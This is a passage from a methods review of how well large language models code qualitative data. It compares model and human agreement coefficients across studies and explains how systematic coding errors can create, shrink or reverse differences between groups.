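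The exception is the last code, on which the models agreed with the panel far more than the two people did. These values are imprecise because a typical code applied to only about ten segments. The 95% interval for the models' 0.50, for example, runs from 0.23 to 0.71.

Hill and colleagues conclude that the models were "non-inferior" to people, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 0.03 on Gwet's AC1. The models averaged 0.93 and the people 0.92. This test was far too easy, because a coder who left the whole transcript blank would also have passed. The codes applied to only 7.8% of the decisions on average, so that coder would have agreed with the panel about 92% of the time and had an AC1 of about 0.92. The same coder's kappa would have been zero, so the matching kappas of the models and the people are better evidence that the models did as well as these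 two people. Those kappas also show that neither the models nor the people reproduced the panel's coding well.

### Too many codes or too few

Several studies have found that models overcode. van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a codebook of ten codes and 31 newspaper articles. One researcher's coding was the reference, and a second researcher agreed with it at an alpha of 0.703. GPT-5 reached 0.487 and Gemini 0.507. The researcher had applied 138 codes, GPT-5 applied 181 and Gemini 183, but the excess was very uneven:

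| Code | Researcher | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted | 16 | 38 | 27 |
| Better internal conditions | 11 | 28 | 29 |
| Care takes a toll | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Discrepancy between society and health care workers | 12 | 14 | 25 |
| Issues around vaccination | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Disappointment in government | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| External support | 19 | 18 | 21 |
| Unease | 10 | 11 | 10 |
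| Problem-solving | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| The great resignation | 20 | 19 | 14 |

GPT-5 applied the first two codes 39 more times than the researcher did, which accounts for nearly all of its total excess of 43. A reader would think from GPT-5's counts that the newspaper's main subject was exhaustion, but from the researcher's counts that it was problem-solving.

Some of the excess may come from how the coders divided the text. The models coded sentence by sentence, while the researcher sometimes marked several sentences as one passage, which counted once. Van den Berkmortel and colleagues think this may also explain part of the low alpha. It can't be the only cause, because it would tend to raise the models' count for every code, and GPT-5 applied four of the ten codes less often than the researcher. The models also applied some codes that were plainly wrong. Both coded a hospital spokesperson's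 remark about paperwork as exhaustion, and "that is the policy we follow in our hospital" as better internal conditions, although the context described no improvement.

GPT-5's total would have been even higher if the researchers had not intervened. Partway through, they told it that not every sentence needed a code, and they kept only codings it gave a confidence of at least 0.80. They then restarted the coding of the articles it had already coded.

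*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) separates overcoding from undercoding. Four medical students had discussed an AI tool for practising clinical cases, and their transcript had 48 segments, each one student's turn to speak. Three people developed a codebook of 49 codes from it, and two of them agreed on a final coding. GPT-4o then considered each code for each segment separately. Its 2,352 decisions divide as follows:

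| | GPT-4o: applied | GPT-4o: not applied |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: applied | 94 | 28 ("misses") |
| Humans: not applied | 57 ("misfires") | 2,173 |

GPT-4o applied 151 codes, 24% more than the human coders did, and 38% of them were misfires. The paper reports misfires as 2.4% of all decisions, which is much lower because most decisions were not to apply a code. GPT-4o found 77% of the codes that the human coders had applied.

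GPT-4o often wrongly applied *synthesizing information*, a code for something students had practised, to features that a student merely wished the tool had. It also tended to miss a thought that continued from one turn to the next. For example, one student said that a simulated consultation had been cut short, then added in the next turn that she had only been explaining to the patient that he was having a heart attack. The human coders applied *prematurely ended encounter* to both turns, but GPT-4o applied it only to the first. Some of its apparent errors were defensible. When the researchers reread the segments that GPT-4o had coded as *excitement*, they found excitement in many of them.

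Models sometimes apply too few codes. In the focus group that Hill and colleagues studied, ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet found only about 30% of the codes that the panel applied. The published scores imply that the models applied roughly 60% as many codes as the panel, while the two human coders applied roughly 85% as many. The panel had chosen the codes after reading the transcript, which may have helped it recognise brief or indirect examples.

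Whether a model overcodes therefore depends partly on how prominent an idea must be before the human coders label it, and codebooks rarely specify this. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, researchers at the RAND Corporation had models rate the relevance of a code to each segment from 1 to 10, then looked for the cut-off that best matched the human labels. The best cut-off was 8 or higher for every model tested. With a cut-off of 6, the models would have applied more codes and matched the human coders less well.

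### Which codes get low agreement

Agreement tends to be higher for codes about concrete things that people name outright. Of the 14 models examined closely in the humanitarian benchmark, only three had unusual difficulty with medical treatment, but nearly all had it with physical safety and most with income. People usually say directly that they need medicine, but they may describe a threat only through what happened to them. Six of the models were weak at recognising discrimination. When a speaker had been refused treatment because of who they were, these models tended to code the main need as medical treatment rather than discrimination. An aid agency relying on that coding might send more medicine to a clinic that was turning people away.

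The "other" code was also difficult, and none of the 14 models scored above 91% on its 40 test answers. The models tended to choose the nearest named need instead. Some also relied on keywords, coding answers as education because the speaker mentioned children.

*Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) found a similar pattern in physics education. Two people agreed on codes for 204 segments from recordings of 14 student groups discussing their engineering projects. Against these codes, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.70 for physics concepts, such as a mention of Newton's second law, and 0.55 for metacognition, where students reflect on their own thinking. GPT-4.5 reached 0.60 for engineering design. With so few segments, each value could easily be off by 0.1, so the themes might rank differently in a larger sample.

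The RAND study found a much larger gap across ten public datasets of news, tweets, interviews and other texts. For codes about sentiment or intent, such as whether a tweet favours Catalan independence or is offensive, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.23. A combination of three models reached 0.71 on 11 codes that the researchers considered clearly defined. A written definition evidently helps, but coding still requires judgement. Among those 11 codes, the values ranged from 0.91 for one about eating disorders to 0.46 for hate speech and 0.45 for one about Wikipedia discussions.

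Some of the low values arose because the model wasn't given rules that the human coders followed. Human coders had to give each Catalan tweet exactly one of three codes, "in favor", "against" or "neutral". The RAND tool considered one code at a time, so it could give a tweet all three or none. When the researchers let it choose among the codes together, kappa rose by an average of 0.18 for codes with such rules. They also gave the model examples of its disagreements with the human labels. After six rounds of four examples each, kappa on the remaining documents had risen by 0.09, with the largest gains for vaguely defined codes.

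Rare codes are harder to assess because few studies include enough instances of them. RAND tested only the most frequent codes in each dataset, usually four, and left out those that applied to less than 1% of the material. Its results therefore don't cover the rare themes that interview researchers often care about most.

### Newer models

Early results are a poor guide to current models. A 2024 study of interviews with 20 patients found a kappa of 0.401 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 now performs far worse than even cheap models. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* tested 59 models on 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research, and the best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of them. These scores are inflated, however, because the benchmark excluded ambiguous posts by keeping only those on which three leading models had agreed.

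Letting a model reason before it answers has affected its agreement with human coders more than using a newer version has. In the humanitarian benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.651 without reasoning and 0.838 with it, and Gemma 4 31B rose from 0.733 to 0.868. The gain was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.815 to 0.853.

In the RAND tests, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 both had a kappa of 0.515, compared with 0.461 for GPT-4o. The researchers had optimised their prompts for GPT-4o, which may have lowered GPT-5's kappa. The human labels often departed from their own codebooks, which probably lowered it too. Models released since April 2026, when KoboToolbox ran its tests, may well code better than any of the models here, but a better model can't raise kappa much if the human labels are inconsistent.

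### Classifying messages that nobody reads

The largest uses of LLM coders are outside academic interview research. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to label users' messages, for example as work-related or not, and as asking for information, having something done or expressing a feeling. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages. The classifiers processed each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a single message often makes little sense alone.

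This privacy rule also prevented anyone from checking the classifiers against human coding of the same messages. The researchers instead compared them with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who had agreed to share them. The Thoughtful Technologist blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that this test used only 149 conversations and its human annotators often disagreed with each other.

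A sample of 149 is enough to detect a very inaccurate classifier for a common category. If half the conversations were about work and kappa were 0.60, the 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.73. But the sample is far too small for rare categories, since one that covers 2% of conversations would appear about three times. People who agree to publish their chats may write about different things from people who expect privacy, and the test doesn't measure how well the classifiers handle topics that only the second group writes about.

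Some categories depend on facts that the text does not contain. Thoughtful Technologist gives the example of someone learning Python, who may be preparing for a new career or doing it for fun. Neither a person nor a model can tell which from a question about a loop, so low agreement on such messages would be a problem with the category, not the classifier.

### What a median kappa of 0.72 combines

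Aco, Liu and Sari (2026), in *The Role of Generative AI in Advancing Educational Technology Research*, reviewed 30 studies that compared models with human coders on interviews, focus groups and similar material. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or a variant of it. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 in the 22 studies that reported it, with a median of 0.72. Aco and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because the studies were too different, but readers could still mistake the median for the agreement they can expect.

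The studies in this section show how different the ingredients of such a median can be:

| Study | Coded by people and models | Reference coding | Model–human coefficient | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian benchmark | 150 synthetic answers, one of nine codes each | two coders, disagreements settled by a third person | alpha 0.17 to 0.92 | alpha 0.94 |
| Hill and colleagues | 124 segments, ten codes | panel of three | kappa 0.31 to 0.35 | kappa 0.25 and 0.42 against the panel |
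| van den Berkmortel and colleagues | 31 articles, ten codes | one researcher | alpha 0.49 and 0.51 | alpha 0.70 |
| Medical education study | 48 segments, 49 codes | consensus | mean kappa 0.71 | coded to consensus |
| Borse and colleagues | 204 segments, four themes | consensus of two | kappa 0.55 to 0.70 | coded to consensus |
| RAND study | samples from public datasets, 33 frequent codes | labels from the original projects | mean kappa 0.52 for the best single model | varied by dataset |

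Three of these studies report a figure close to the review's median, but the figures measure different things. RAND's 0.71 is for three models combined, on the one-third of its codes with the clearest definitions. The medical education study's 0.71 is a simple average over 49 codes, whose kappas ranged from 0 to 1. The 0.70 in Borse and colleagues is for one theme, using the model and settings that worked best for it.

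Averaging kappas over many codes is risky when each code is rare. In the medical education transcript, the human coders applied each code to two or three of the 48 segments on average. If they applied a code to two segments and the model applied it to the same two, kappa is 1. If the model applied it to only one of them, kappa is 0.66. Nineteen of the 49 codes scored above 0.80, but many of those scores must depend on a few decisions. A single kappa calculated from all 2,352 decisions is 0.67, compared with an average of 0.71.

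Tuning prompts on the test data raises the figures further. Borse and colleagues tried different models, prompts and randomness settings on the same segments they used to calculate kappa. Reporting the best combination for each theme raised kappa by 0.14 on average. Some of that gain is probably real, but some will be luck, because the best of many attempts on one sample usually does worse on the next. They acknowledge this risk. RAND raised GPT-4.1's kappa from 0.52 to 0.59 by adjusting a single setting, using the human labels to choose the best cut-off for each code. The higher figure fairly represents agreement when a researcher adjusts the tool while using it, but only new segments would show whether the improvement lasts.

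The human figures can be inflated too. The panel in Hill and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.931 before it settled its disagreements, far above any other coder in that study. But one member coded the transcript first, and the second reviewed that coding and marked what looked wrong. People who check someone else's work tend to let doubtful cases stand, so this figure doesn't show what two independent coders would have achieved. RAND's researchers reported that when two of them independently classified the causes of the models' errors, their kappa was 0.11. After several meetings it was 0.91, which on its own would suggest that the categories were easy to apply.

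The review has its own weaknesses. Its table of reliability results gives kappas for only five of the 22 studies, and one of those is given only as "above 0.6", so readers can't recalculate the median. It also lists Borse and colleagues' recordings of physics students as healthcare interviews. The highest kappa, 0.907, came from a study of a single interview with a therapist, and eight of the 30 studies used fewer than ten transcripts. Aco and colleagues suspect that small samples and repeated prompt changes have inflated the published values, and that researchers whose models agreed poorly with people have been slower to publish.

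## Can an agreement coefficient tell random errors from systematic ones?

Kappa and alpha depend on how many segments two coders disagree about and, to a small extent, on the direction of the disagreements, but not on who was speaking in those segments. Two models with the same coefficient can therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a study compares day and night staff in the home-care interviews. A person and a model both code 200 segments for *unpredictable hours*, 100 from each group, and we treat the person's coding as correct. The person applies the code to 40 segments in each group, so the groups complain equally often. The model gets 18 of the 200 segments wrong. The table shows four ways this could happen:

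| The model's 18 errors | Both yes / human only / model only / both no | Kappa | Day staff, model's rate | Night staff, model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 misses and 9 false applications, balanced within each group | 71 / 9 / 9 / 111 | 0.81 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 misses among day staff, 9 false applications among night staff | 71 / 9 / 9 / 111 | 0.81 | 31% | 49% |
| 18 false applications, 9 in each group | 80 / 0 / 18 / 102 | 0.82 | 49% | 49% |
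| 18 false applications, all among night staff | 80 / 0 / 18 / 102 | 0.82 | 40% | 58% |

Kappa passes the 0.80 threshold in every row, but in two of the rows the study finds that night staff complain more often, by 18 percentage points, when there is no difference. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for either false difference, so a researcher would probably publish it.

Choosing another coefficient would not help. A model that wrongly codes nine segments in each group produces the same four counts as a model that wrongly codes 18 segments from night staff. Kappa, alpha, PABAK, AC1 and positive agreement use only these counts, so each has the same value for both models (alpha, for example, is 0.818). Kappa is slightly higher for the models that only overcode than for those with balanced totals, partly because of the paradox that it rises when coders use a code at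 different rates.

### What errors do to a comparison

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare groups of patients using imperfect diagnoses. They describe errors with two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true instances that the coder finds, and specificity (Sp) is the share of segments without the code that the coder correctly leaves uncoded. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give the rate that a study should expect to measure in a group whose true rate is R:

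measured rate = R × Se + (1 − R) × (1 − Sp)

The model finds a share Se of the true instances and adds false applications to a share 1 − Sp of the rest. If Se and Sp are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's measured rate from the other's gives:

measured difference = (R₁ − R₂) × Se − (R₁ − R₂) × (1 − Sp) = (R₁ − R₂) × (Se + Sp − 1)

Equal error rates therefore can't create a difference between groups, but they shrink a real one. The model with balanced errors found 71 of the 80 true instances and left 111 of the other 120 segments uncoded, so Se is 0.8875, Sp is 0.925 and the factor is 0.8125. If the true rates were 30% for day staff and 50% for night staff, this model would measure about 32% and 48%, shrinking the difference from 20 points to about 16.

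The factor of 0.8125 is also the model's exact kappa. The two are always equal when the model and the human apply the code equally often in the sample. A kappa of 0.81 then means that differences between groups will come out about 19% too small, which is more concrete than a label such as "substantial". This holds only if the model's error rates are the same in every group, and kappa provides no evidence of that.

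A classifier can greatly shrink the difference between two groups even when its overall count is nearly right. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes a classifier that finds half of the sentences expressing a value and wrongly flags 5% of the others. When 10% of sentences express the value, it flags 9.5%, but it reduces an 8-point difference between two groups of documents to 3.6 points. The difference shrinks because the group that expresses the value more often has a larger share of sentences the classifier can miss and a smaller share it can wrongly flag.

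Equal error rates distort some findings more than others. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, imagine a trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond, a ratio of 2. If the only errors are missed responders, at the same rate in both groups, the measured ratio is still 2, although the difference shrinks. If the only error is counting 5% of the non-responders in each group as responders, the ratio falls to 1.88. A finding such as "twice as often" is therefore more vulnerable to overcoding than to undercoding.

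When ratings are on a scale, a constant error can distort a regression less than random errors do. Fang and colleagues simulated a regression of students' performance on the specificity of their goals, with a true slope of 0.50. Rating every goal one point too high gave an estimated slope of 0.49, the same as with perfect ratings, whereas random errors reduced it to 0.29. But a yes/no code can't shift every segment by the same amount, because a segment that already has the code can't receive it again. A model that wrongly adds the code at the same rate in two groups will therefore shrink a real difference between them.

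When the error rates differ between groups, a difference can appear from nothing. If both groups have the same true rate R, the false difference between group 2 and group 1 is:

R × (Se₂ − Se₁) + (1 − R) × (Sp₁ − Sp₂)

The model that overcodes only night staff has a sensitivity of 1 in both groups. Its specificity is 1 for day staff and 0.70 (42/60) for night staff. The result is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is the 18 points in the table.

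Unequal error rates can also hide or exaggerate a real effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which three annotators with different kinds of errors recorded adverse events. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of a logistic regression. The annotator with random errors had the lowest accuracy but produced the closest estimate, 0.62. An annotator who missed events in the treatment group produced an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. One who missed events in the control group produced an estimate of 1.43.

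Systematic coding errors are a danger to a comparison when they are related to a variable in the analysis. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, say that misclassification by computational tools is "never unstructured". This is plausible, since a model doesn't hit the wrong key as a tired person might. But an LLM coder that is confused by double negatives will do little to distort a comparison of day and night staff if both groups use double negatives equally often.

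### How much can a high kappa conceal?

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. But when two groups of equal size are compared, the false difference between them can't exceed twice the share of segments that the model miscodes. An error rate of 9% can therefore add at most 18 percentage points, and two rows of the table reach that limit.

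The limit is much less reassuring for a small group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments come from night staff, and the human again applies the code to 40% of each group. If the model makes 50 errors, all of them applying the code to night-staff segments where the human did not, it codes 40% of day-staff segments and 90% of night-staff segments. Accuracy is 95% and kappa is 0.90. A researcher who saw only those two figures would have no reason to suspect that the model's errors had created the 50-point difference.

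Coding more material doesn't remove systematic error. The European Food Safety Authority notes in its *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* that such errors would remain even in an infinitely large study. If the model that overcodes night staff coded 2,000 segments instead of 200, with the same proportions, the false difference would still be 18 points, but its p-value would drop from about 0.01 to less than one in a trillion. If the error rates were equal, a larger corpus would make a real difference easier to detect, although the estimate would still be too small. This matters for LLM coders because researchers use them to code far more text than people could.

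### A simulation of random and patterned mistakes

Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold applies only if disagreements are random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when disagreements aren't random, using simulated data so that they knew the correct labels. They focused on labels for training a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from features of the text. If a coder's mistakes follow a pattern, the classifier can learn them too.

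They generated 3,000 samples, each with a feature that could take five values and one of five almost equally common labels. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, who made random mistakes in one version and overused the least common label in the other. They created 200 sets of labels with kappas from 0 to 1 and repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between the feature and the labels. Each time, they trained a neural network on 2,000 samples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the coder's labels and once against the correct ones.

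When the mistakes were random, the network matched the correct labels better than it matched the coder's. The mistakes had no pattern for it to learn, so some of its apparent errors were cases where it was right and the coder was wrong. A researcher without the correct labels would have underestimated the network.

When the coder overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappas, this made the network look more accurate than it was, because the test labels contained the same mistake. The kappa needed to avoid this depended on the strength of the real relationship. If the relationship was very strong, the results were misleading only below a kappa of about 0.55. If it was moderate or strong, they were misleading at values researchers commonly accept, and if it was weak, they could be misleading even above 0.8. Using alpha instead of kappa made little difference.

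Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, objects that these mistakes were synthetic, so the simulation shows only that the problem is possible, not that it occurs in real annotation. The objection is fair if the simulation is used to show how common the problem is, but a possible case is enough to show that a kappa of 0.8 doesn't guarantee sound results. Overusing a label isn't an unusual mistake either, as GPT-5's coding of the newspaper articles about nurses showed.

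### Patterns that a researcher can detect

Researchers who have the labels as well as the coefficient can look for patterns in the disagreements. The simplest check is to compare how often each coder applied the code, a suggestion that Reidsma and Carletta credit to Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara. In the example, the models that overcode applied *unpredictable hours* 98 times and the human applied it 80 times. In all 18 disagreements, the model applied the code and the human did not. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all 18 would go the same way in about one in 131,000 samples.

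Comparing how often the model and the human apply a code can show that the model overcodes, but not which participants this affects. The totals can also match when the model's errors are systematic. The model that misses nine segments from day staff and wrongly codes nine from night staff applies the code 80 times, as often as the human, but creates an 18-point difference between the two groups.

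A negative coefficient is another warning sign. Krippendorff attributes alphas below zero to systematic disagreement or sampling error. A model that applied the opposite of the code's definition might score below zero, but it would be easy to reject, so models with high coefficients are more worrying.

Most reliability measures do not distinguish systematic from random disagreement, so Krippendorff also developed measures of each to report alongside alpha, in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008). These additional measures can help a team find and fix unclear coding instructions. But no measure that uses only the two coders' labels can reveal an error that depends on the speaker, because the labels don't record who was speaking.

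When coders choose among several codes, a researcher can check which codes they confuse. In their paper on the software library *DKPro Agreement*, Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues (2014) recommend calculating agreement separately for each code and each coder, because an overall score is of limited use for diagnosing systematic problems. In one of their examples, alpha is 0.64 overall, but 0.71 for one code and 0.38 for another.

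Reidsma and Carletta propose a test that uses only the items on which two coders disagreed. They argue that if the disagreements have no pattern, one coder's label should be unrelated to the other's. If one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other labels both correctly, the same mismatch will keep appearing, and the test may detect it. Reidsma and Carletta acknowledge that the test can miss patterns, for example when too few items have labels from both coders.

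The test is useless for a single yes/no code, because whenever two coders disagree, one must have said yes and the other no. With three or more codes, it needs an adjustment, because two coders who disagree can't have chosen the same code, and this alone can produce an association in an ordinary test. For example, three codes allow six possible mismatches. If 24 disagreements were spread evenly over them, an ordinary chi-squared test would still show a significant association, with a p-value of about 0.02. A version of the test that excludes the combinations where the coders agree avoids this problem.

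Finding an error that depends on the speaker requires comparing the groups directly. Artstein advises calculating agreement separately for each part of the data, and gives an invented example with 100 questions and 100 statements. Two coders decide whether each question is an offer or a request for information, and whether each statement is an offer or an assertion. Alpha is 0.06 for the questions and 0.19 for the statements, but 0.70 for both together. The coders can hardly recognise offers, but they score well overall because they can tell a question from a statement.

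Calculating kappa by group exposes the model that overcodes only night staff, because its kappa is 1 for day staff and 0.65 for night staff. But it doesn't expose the model that misses segments from day staff and wrongly codes segments from night staff. That model's kappa is 0.81 for day staff and 0.82 for night staff, and it agrees with the human on 91% of segments in each group. To detect the difference, the researcher needs to compare misses and false applications separately across the groups, or at least compare how often the model and the human apply the code in each group. The human applies it to 40% of segments in both groups, while the model applies it to 31% for day staff and 49% for night staff.

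*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's disagreement with human annotators depended on the annotators' demographic group. In two of three datasets, the rate of disagreement did not differ significantly between groups. The largest gap was in the third dataset, where the model disagreed with Black evaluators on 38% of labels and with other ethnic groups on 23% to 30%. These tests compared total error rates, so they could also miss errors that go in opposite directions in different groups.

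A small sample may not contain enough errors to compare. Suppose the model wrongly applies *unpredictable hours* to 10% of the night-staff segments that lack it, but makes no such errors on day-staff segments. This raises the night staff's rate from 40% to 46%. If a person checks 50 segments, half from each group, about 15 will be night-staff segments without the code. There is a one in five chance that the model will have coded all 15 correctly. In a corpus of 10,000 segments, the false difference of 6 points would be highly significant. Researchers can also test only the variables they have recorded. If the model misreads a regional dialect and the study did not record where people grew up, they cannot compare speakers of that dialect with everyone else.

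### Who is wrong?

A pattern in the disagreements doesn't show which coder caused it. The example treated the human coding as correct, but night staff may complain less directly than day staff, and the model that applied the code to 18 more of their segments might have correctly coded complaints that the person missed. The 18-point difference would then be real and absent from the human coding, but the table of counts would be the same.

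Some disagreements may occur without either coder making an error. Baden and colleagues call a disagreement valid if it reflects an ambiguity in the text and would recur with other coders. If night staff speak more ambiguously than day staff, that alone could make a model and a person disagree more often about the night staff's segments.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) tried to separate subjective from ambiguous items by combining two agreement measures. The idea was that people with different but stable opinions would disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, whereas people who found an item ambiguous would disagree with both each other and their own earlier answers. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. On average, they agreed with each other 67% of the time and with their own earlier answers 74% of the time. Two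 researchers then judged whether disputed items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their judgements did not match the pattern of agreement. They also agreed poorly with each other, with scores from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. The experiment was small, but it suggests that even a second coefficient may not identify the cause of a disagreement, so someone still has to read the segments.

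### Biases that the model and the human share

The checks for patterns all depend on disagreements, so they cannot find an error that both coders make. Suppose day and night staff complain equally often, but the person and the model both mistake the same 18 remarks by night staff for complaints. Both will report complaint rates of 40% for day staff and 58% for night staff. Kappa is 1, the totals match in each group, and there are no disagreements to examine. Improving the prompt until the model matches the human coding would only make the model more likely to repeat the person's mistake.

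Krippendorff warns that agreement can be deceptively high when coders are close acquaintances or have an interest in the study's outcome. Coders can also share a bias because they lack the same knowledge. Artstein describes a study in which annotators read phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" and judged how likely the doctor who wrote them thought the diagnosis was. Those with medical training tended to judge the diagnosis as more likely than those without. Since doctors write these notes for other doctors, the trained annotators were probably closer to what the writer meant. Two people without medical training could have agreed closely while both underestimating the doctor's confidence. Their agreement with each other would not have revealed this error, which showed up when they were compared with a doctor.

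A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may well share some of their misunderstandings. But models' biases can also differ from people's, as *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* notes, citing Giorgi and colleagues. Comparing a model with a human coder can reveal a bias that only one of them has. If both misunderstand how night staff talk about their hours, the researcher needs evidence from someone who doesn't, such as a member of the night staff.

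## What do systematic coding errors do to a study's findings?

The invented home-care interviews in the previous section showed how a model's mistakes could create a difference between two groups. Researchers have looked for this effect in real data by having models label texts that people had already coded, then running the same analysis on both sets of labels. The models' errors often varied with the speaker or the subject, and some findings disappeared or reversed. But in several of the worst cases, the models agreed poorly with the human coders, so a low kappa would have been a warning.

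### Interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) tested three models on interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees live alongside Bangladeshi hosts. Interviewers had asked 2,407 parents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, treating each question and its answer as one segment.

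The study used 19 codes, many of which required judgement. The *ambition* codes covered concrete goals, such as wanting a child to become a doctor. The *aspiration* codes covered secular or religious values, such as living with dignity. The *capacity* codes recorded parents' ability to pursue these hopes, including whether they had the money, knew what steps to take or relied on God.

The models were GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. For each code, the prompt contained a definition and four worked examples, and the model had to explain its reasoning before answering. Ashwin and colleagues compared the models with iQual, a method they had helped develop, which trains a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels. They measured F1 (the same as positive agreement) and accuracy on interviews that iQual had not seen in training:

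| Coder | Mean F1 | Accuracy | Codes, out of 19, where errors varied with interview characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 97% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 91% | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.29 | 85% | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.27 | 85% | 8 |

All three language models applied codes more often than the sociologists did, and by different amounts for different codes. The sociologists applied *secular aspirations* about 1.2 times as often as *religious aspirations*, while GPT-3.5 applied it about three times as often. Someone relying on GPT-3.5 would have greatly underestimated the place of religion in these parents' hopes.

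The last column of the table comes from a test for differential error. For each code, Ashwin and colleagues used a regression to see whether characteristics such as refugee status, education, sex, income and experience of trauma predicted a model's errors. At a 5% significance level, about one of the 19 codes would fail this test by chance, but GPT-3.5 failed it on ten.

A model can fail this test even if its error rates are the same for every group. Suppose it correctly applies a code to 80% of the answers that fit it and wrongly applies it to 30% of the rest, for hosts and refugees alike. If the code fits 10% of hosts' answers and 20% of refugees', the model will apply it to 35% and 40%. It overcodes hosts by 25 points and refugees by 20, so the test would detect a pattern, although the only effect is to shrink a real difference from 10 points to 5. The regression also included the survey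 round, and for parents' *high ability* to support their child, GPT-3.5's errors varied strongly with the round but not significantly with any characteristic of the family.

All three language models applied *no ambition* too often, especially when the parent had less schooling. For GPT-3.5, overcoding was about 6 percentage points higher for parents with ten fewer years of schooling. Equal error rates would produce this pattern only if better-educated parents more often lacked ambition for their children, which seems unlikely. A study using these codes to test whether education makes parents more ambitious would therefore have exaggerated the link.

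Ashwin and colleagues also show that coding errors can change a study's findings. In the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed *low educational ambition* significantly more often than hosts did, but this difference disappeared in GPT-3.5's coding. GPT-3.5's coding also suggested that parents had lower educational ambitions when their eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' coding gave no evidence of this, and iQual's larger sample gave weak evidence of the opposite.

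The comparison somewhat favours iQual. The test for differential error covered 667 interviews, but only 200 were excluded from iQual's training, so its good result may partly reflect interviews it was trained on. iQual was also trained on the sociologists' codes, so if they had consistently misread refugees, it would have reproduced the mistake and still passed the test. Machine translation may also have contributed to the language models' errors, because they were given English versions of interviews conducted in Bengali or Rohingya.

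Kappa would have shown that all three language models were weak. For a yes/no code, kappa can't exceed F1, so GPT-3.5's average kappa was at most 0.41. A researcher who required a kappa of at least 0.67 would have rejected both GPT-3.5 and iQual. The study is good evidence that a model's errors can depend on who is speaking, but it doesn't show whether they still do when kappa is high.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are also long outdated. Ashwin and colleagues added Llama 3 to the journal version, which appeared online in 2025, but that model is now outdated too. In 2023 they wrote that training a small model on human codes was "probably preferable", which they softened to "may be preferable" in the journal version.

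### Wrong conclusions about 2,361 hypotheses

One set of interviews can't show how common such distortions are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, party manifestos, news articles and survey answers. They used at least five prompts per task and collected 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a code is more common in one group of texts than another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses used information such as the author's sex or party, and the rest divided texts by keyword, such as tweets with and without the word "Trump". Baumann and colleagues ran each regression once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and counted three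 outcomes as wrong:

- **False effect**: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- **Missed effect**: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
- **Reversed effect**: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

| Coder | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
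| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels assigned at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The rate of false effects is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, while the rates of missed and reversed effects are shares of those for which they did. The overall risk is the sum of all three rates divided by two. The often-quoted 31% is GPT-4o's overall risk, not simply the share of hypotheses it got wrong. The two would be equal if human labels had shown a significant difference for exactly half of the hypotheses. The 31% is best compared with the 53% for random labels, which contain no information.

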